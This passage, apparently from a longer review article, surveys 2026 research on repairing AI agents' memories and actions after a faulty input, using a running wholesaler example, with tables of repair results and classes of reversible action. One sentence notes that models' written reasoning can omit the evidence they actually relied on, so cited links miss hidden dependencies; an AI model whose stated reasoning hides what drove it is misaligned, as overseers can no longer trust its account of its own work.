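Wang, Yu and colleagues tested the method on 150 invented cases from shopping, travel and customer support. They planted a faulty memory in each case and kept only cases where it changed the agent's final answer. Using GPT-4o, the repaired agent gave the right answer in 85.3% of cases. The best alternative, in which a language model reads the failed run and proposes a repair, reached 77.3%, and rollback repair used 41.8% fewer model calls. Erasing the agent's whole memory worked in only 40.7% of cases, because the agent also lost facts it needed.

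They then loaded each repaired memory into a fresh agent and repeated the last request. With rollback repair, the agent gave a wrong answer again in 26.6% of the cases that had been right, compared with 12.1% for the model-written repairs. Converting the percentages into cases changes the ranking:

| Model | Repair method | Right at first | Wrong on repetition | Still right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
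| GPT-4o | Model-written | 116 | 14 | 102 |
| GPT-4o | Rollback repair | 128 | 34 | 94 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Model-written | 111 | 12 | 99 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Rollback repair | 110 | 10 | 100 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Model-written | 92 | 18 | 74 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Rollback repair | 99 | 6 | 93 |

Model-written repairs permanently fixed more cases than rollback repair with GPT-4o, but rollback repair did as well or better with the two newer models. Each row comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

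Of GPT-4o's 34 relapses, 25 involved an outdated memory that the agent should have replaced earlier. Deleting the old fact doesn't supply the new one, which may be why the fresh agent failed again. Rerunning every step that could be rerun left 117 cases still correct, but took 24 model calls per case instead of 5.7.

A second test used 50 tasks adapted from an existing benchmark. Most of them had several false memories that supported the same wrong answer. Rollback repair fixed 68.0% of the tasks, compared with 54.0% for the next best method, but 5.9% of rollback repair's fixes failed when repeated.

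An auditor may care more about which of the agent's claims the fault affected than about the new answer. Rollback repair corrected more answers than the model-written repairs did with GPT-4o, but it was less accurate at identifying the affected claims. On the 150 cases, the claims it invalidated matched the affected ones with an F1 score of 57%, against 95% for the model-written repairs.

The tests also provide little evidence about how the software cleans later memories. Across the 150 cases, 141 of the 143 memories in the path of a fault counted as independently supported, and the software quarantined none of the 143.

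### Who supplies the links, and how much support is enough

Rollback repair assumes that the software around the agent already logs the links. Wang, Yu and colleagues don't try to infer missing links from an ordinary log, and they warn that a missing link can hide part of the damage. But in their agent, the model supplies many of the identifiers. The prompts tell it to cite the evidence for each claim and plan, and the software copies those citations into the log, which makes them declared links. If the model relied on the false note but cited only the stock figure, the tracing would never reach O19. In the hint experiments, models' written reasoning had omissions of this kind.

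The support check has a different weakness, because one sound source for part of a plan is enough to keep all of it. In the paper's example, a plan sets a destination and a budget. If the plan cites a sound source for the destination, the software keeps the whole plan, even if the budget came from a false memory. The plan behind O19 sets a vendor and a quantity. A stock check from before the agent read the note is a sound source for the quantity, so the software would keep the order with Vendor B.

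Removing the support check raised the share of correct answers from 85.3% to 88.0%, a gain of four cases, but it also led to 14% more model calls and the loss of 1.4% of the sound memories. A stricter version could examine each part of a plan separately, similar to how ProvenanceGuard examines each argument of a tool call. The stock figure would then justify the 200 units, and the software would rerun the choice of vendor.

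### Would the claim survive without its premise?

Most companies have logs without such links. A later paper with the same lead author, *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), uses a model to recover the links from the history of an agent's interactions.

In one case, a parcel is addressed to 12 Elm Street. A courier label uses that address, a Thursday delivery estimate uses the label, and an email announcing Thursday delivery is waiting to be sent. The customer then asks for delivery to 88 Oak Avenue. This request directly contradicts only the old address, but the label, the estimate and the email are no longer justified because they all depend on it. A gift note in the same parcel is unaffected because it doesn't depend on the address.

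The system, StateGraph, first marks whatever the new information directly contradicts. It then collects pairs of items that might be linked, using clues such as a shared subject, a tool call that used one item and produced the other, or the word "because". For each likely link, it asks a model whether the dependent item would still hold if the premise were no longer valid and all other evidence stayed the same. The answer determines the type of link:

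| Link | The model's answer | If the premise fails and nothing else supports the item |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | The item would not hold | The item becomes invalid, and the software checks whatever depends on it |
| Weak | The premise helped, but the item is merely in doubt or has other support | The item becomes uncertain, and the software goes no further |
| None | The item would be unaffected | Nothing changes |

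At the wholesaler, the claim "Vendor A can't deliver P" would depend strictly on T7. The note that Vendor A is unreliable might depend on T7 weakly, if Vendor A had also made a late delivery in March. After the correction, the claim would become invalid and the note uncertain, so a buyer could look at the March delivery before deciding what to do with the note.

An item with a strict link can be kept even if its premise fails, because StateGraph then searches again for other support, including evidence that arrived after it first evaluated the link. For example, a second-vendor policy adopted last week could justify keeping an order from last month.

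NeuroTaint's judge predicts whether an agent would still have acted without some input, whereas StateGraph's model judges whether a claim would still hold. StateGraph's links show only what supports a claim, so they can help a buyer decide whether to keep O18, but they can't establish that T7 led the agent to place it.

### Long chains and missing links

Wang, Zhao and colleagues wrote 50 cases to test the system, 40 of which contained items that should lose their support. StateGraph identified these items with an F1 score of 79.5%. CUPMem, the best existing memory system in the comparison, scored 64.3% in the paper's own reimplementation. The gap was 7 percentage points for chains of one link and 26 points for chains of three or more.

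The tests also show the trade-off between missing and surplus links. StateGraph wrongly invalidated 5.2% of the items it should have kept and missed 10.8% of those it should have invalidated. A version that invalidated everything it reached raised wrongful invalidations to 25.0% and lowered misses only to 9.5%. Checking for other support and treating weak links differently therefore saved a lot of sound material with only a small increase in misses.

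StateGraph was worse at finding the links themselves. Only 62.5% of the links marked in the cases became candidates. It still found many of the consequences because its first step, which compares new information with existing items, sometimes catches a dependent item directly. With link-following switched off, it scored 71.2% on chains of one link but only 17.9% on chains of three or more.

These results are preliminary. The same model proposes the links, judges them and looks for other support, so it may repeat one mistake at every stage. Human annotators agreed only moderately on the type of dependency, with a kappa of 0.56 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The researchers no longer had a record of how many runs they had made, and for similar reasons they left out the results on whether the agent then took the right action.

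### Stopping a conclusion before others rest on it

It may be easier to prevent a bad decision than to trace its effects. Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPREWIND*, work with agents that research a question on the web and write a report. Before such an agent adopts a conclusion, the software estimates three quantities between 0 and 1, partly from a model's predictions:

- κ, how strongly the conclusion would narrow the competing explanations
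- λ, the share of the evidence that contradicts it
- γ, how much later work somebody would have to redo if it proved wrong

With c as the estimated chance that further research would expose a mistake, the risk is

(κ + λ + γ) / 3 × (1 − c)

and the software blocks the conclusion if the risk exceeds 0.35. It also blocks any claim whose evidence is closely divided.

Suppose κ is 0.9, λ is 0 and γ is 0.6 for "Vendor A is down", which makes the first factor 0.5. If the agent is likely to hear from Vendor A anyway, so that c is 0.5, the risk is 0.25 and the agent may go ahead. If c is only 0.2, the risk is 0.40 and the agent has to look for more evidence, perhaps by contacting Vendor A.

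λ is 0 here because nothing in the context contradicts the ticket, not because anybody has confirmed it. Abaskohi and colleagues found the same weakness in their failed runs, where reliable but incomplete evidence made a conclusion look safer than it was.

If strong contrary evidence arrives after the agent has adopted a conclusion, the software withdraws the conclusion and marks the plans and drafts that relied on it as out of date. This rollback keeps findings with independent support and needs no further model calls. On 100 research tasks with GPT-4o, the original agent found 16.2% of the insights in the reference answers. That rose to 17.8% with rollback alone, 19.0% with blocking alone and 19.6% with both. Blocking helped more and, unlike rollback, doesn't need a complete record of what came later. In some failed runs, rollback left an outdated item in place because its link was missing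 or had the wrong type.

### Beliefs and effects in the world

All three systems mainly repair an agent's memories, claims and drafts. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, separate these from the agent's effects on the world. Software can always restore an agent's beliefs by cutting its context back to an earlier point. Whether it can reverse an action depends on the action:

| Class | What undoing it takes | Example at the wholesaler |
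|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Nothing, because the action changed nothing | Checking the stock |
| Reversible | An exact inverse | Setting a flag on product P |
| Compensable | A further action that makes the result acceptable, at some cost | Cancelling O18 for a fee |
| Irreversible | No remedy, or only a prohibitively expensive one | Payment Y1 once it has settled |

Zhai and colleagues prove that once an agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with what the user now wants, no planning method can avoid having to compensate for it. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, but it matters in practice because even a better model can't unsend the customer's email. Software that held all such emails for an hour would have given the helpdesk some time to correct the ticket.

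Their own rollback method returns to the point just before the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions. It reverses or compensates for the actions after that point, as far as possible, then makes a new plan. In tests on simulated tools, a model rated the results 3.07 out of 5, about the same as the 3.17 for starting from scratch. The method discarded an average of 0.78 completed actions per run, compared with 11.41 when starting from scratch.

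But this rule undoes all later actions, including those that don't depend on the conflicting one. At the wholesaler, it would go back to the cancellation of O17 and undo the printer repair along with O18. The wholesaler's correction came hours later, but the low average suggests that in the tests, the new instructions usually arrived right after the conflicting action, when there was little unrelated work to lose.

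Database engineers have long handled such cases with sagas. As *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains, a saga divides a long job into small transactions and pairs each with an operation that compensates for it. Papers differ on whether an email fits this scheme. Zhai and colleagues count it as compensable because the sender can send a correction. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives email as an example of an irreversible action, and requires explicit permission in advance for actions without a remedy. A correction would tell the wholesaler's customer the truth, but it wouldn't recover a sale if the customer had already bought product P elsewhere.

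The wholesaler may not know whether a remedy worked. If its request to cancel O18 ends in an error message, Vendor B may still have cancelled the order just before the connection failed. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) says that an error from a web request doesn't by itself prove that the action had no effect. The buyer should check the order's status with Vendor B before trying again.

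### How rare rollback is

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. Only 27 offer any form of rollback, whether restoring an agent's memory, unwinding a half-finished task or reversing an effect outside the agent. The survey describes the last of these as rarer still. As of June 2026, none of the surveyed works reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it took. The tests of rollback repair appeared two months later, but they cover memory and answers, not outside effects.

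Restoring an agent can also do new damage. Ding and colleagues describe how an agent that restarts from a saved point may word its requests slightly differently the second time, so the receiving system treats a repeated payment as a new one and pays twice. To prevent this, the software has to record each irreversible action and give the restarted agent the recorded result instead of sending the request again.

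The agent also needs to know why it is starting again. If the wholesaler restored the context from before step 1 and changed nothing else, the agent would probably open T7, believe it and cancel O17 again. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes a tool that returns an agent to an earlier state and gives it a lesson about what went wrong. Here the lesson would be that the flood was at a different plant.

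The wholesaler must also choose the sequence of its repairs. Reinstating O17 requires Vendor A's agreement, and Vendor A may have sold the 200 units to somebody else by noon. If the buyer cancels O18 before asking Vendor A, the wholesaler could end up with neither order. The email should wait until the buyer has settled this, because if O18 stays, there may be a two-day delay after all.
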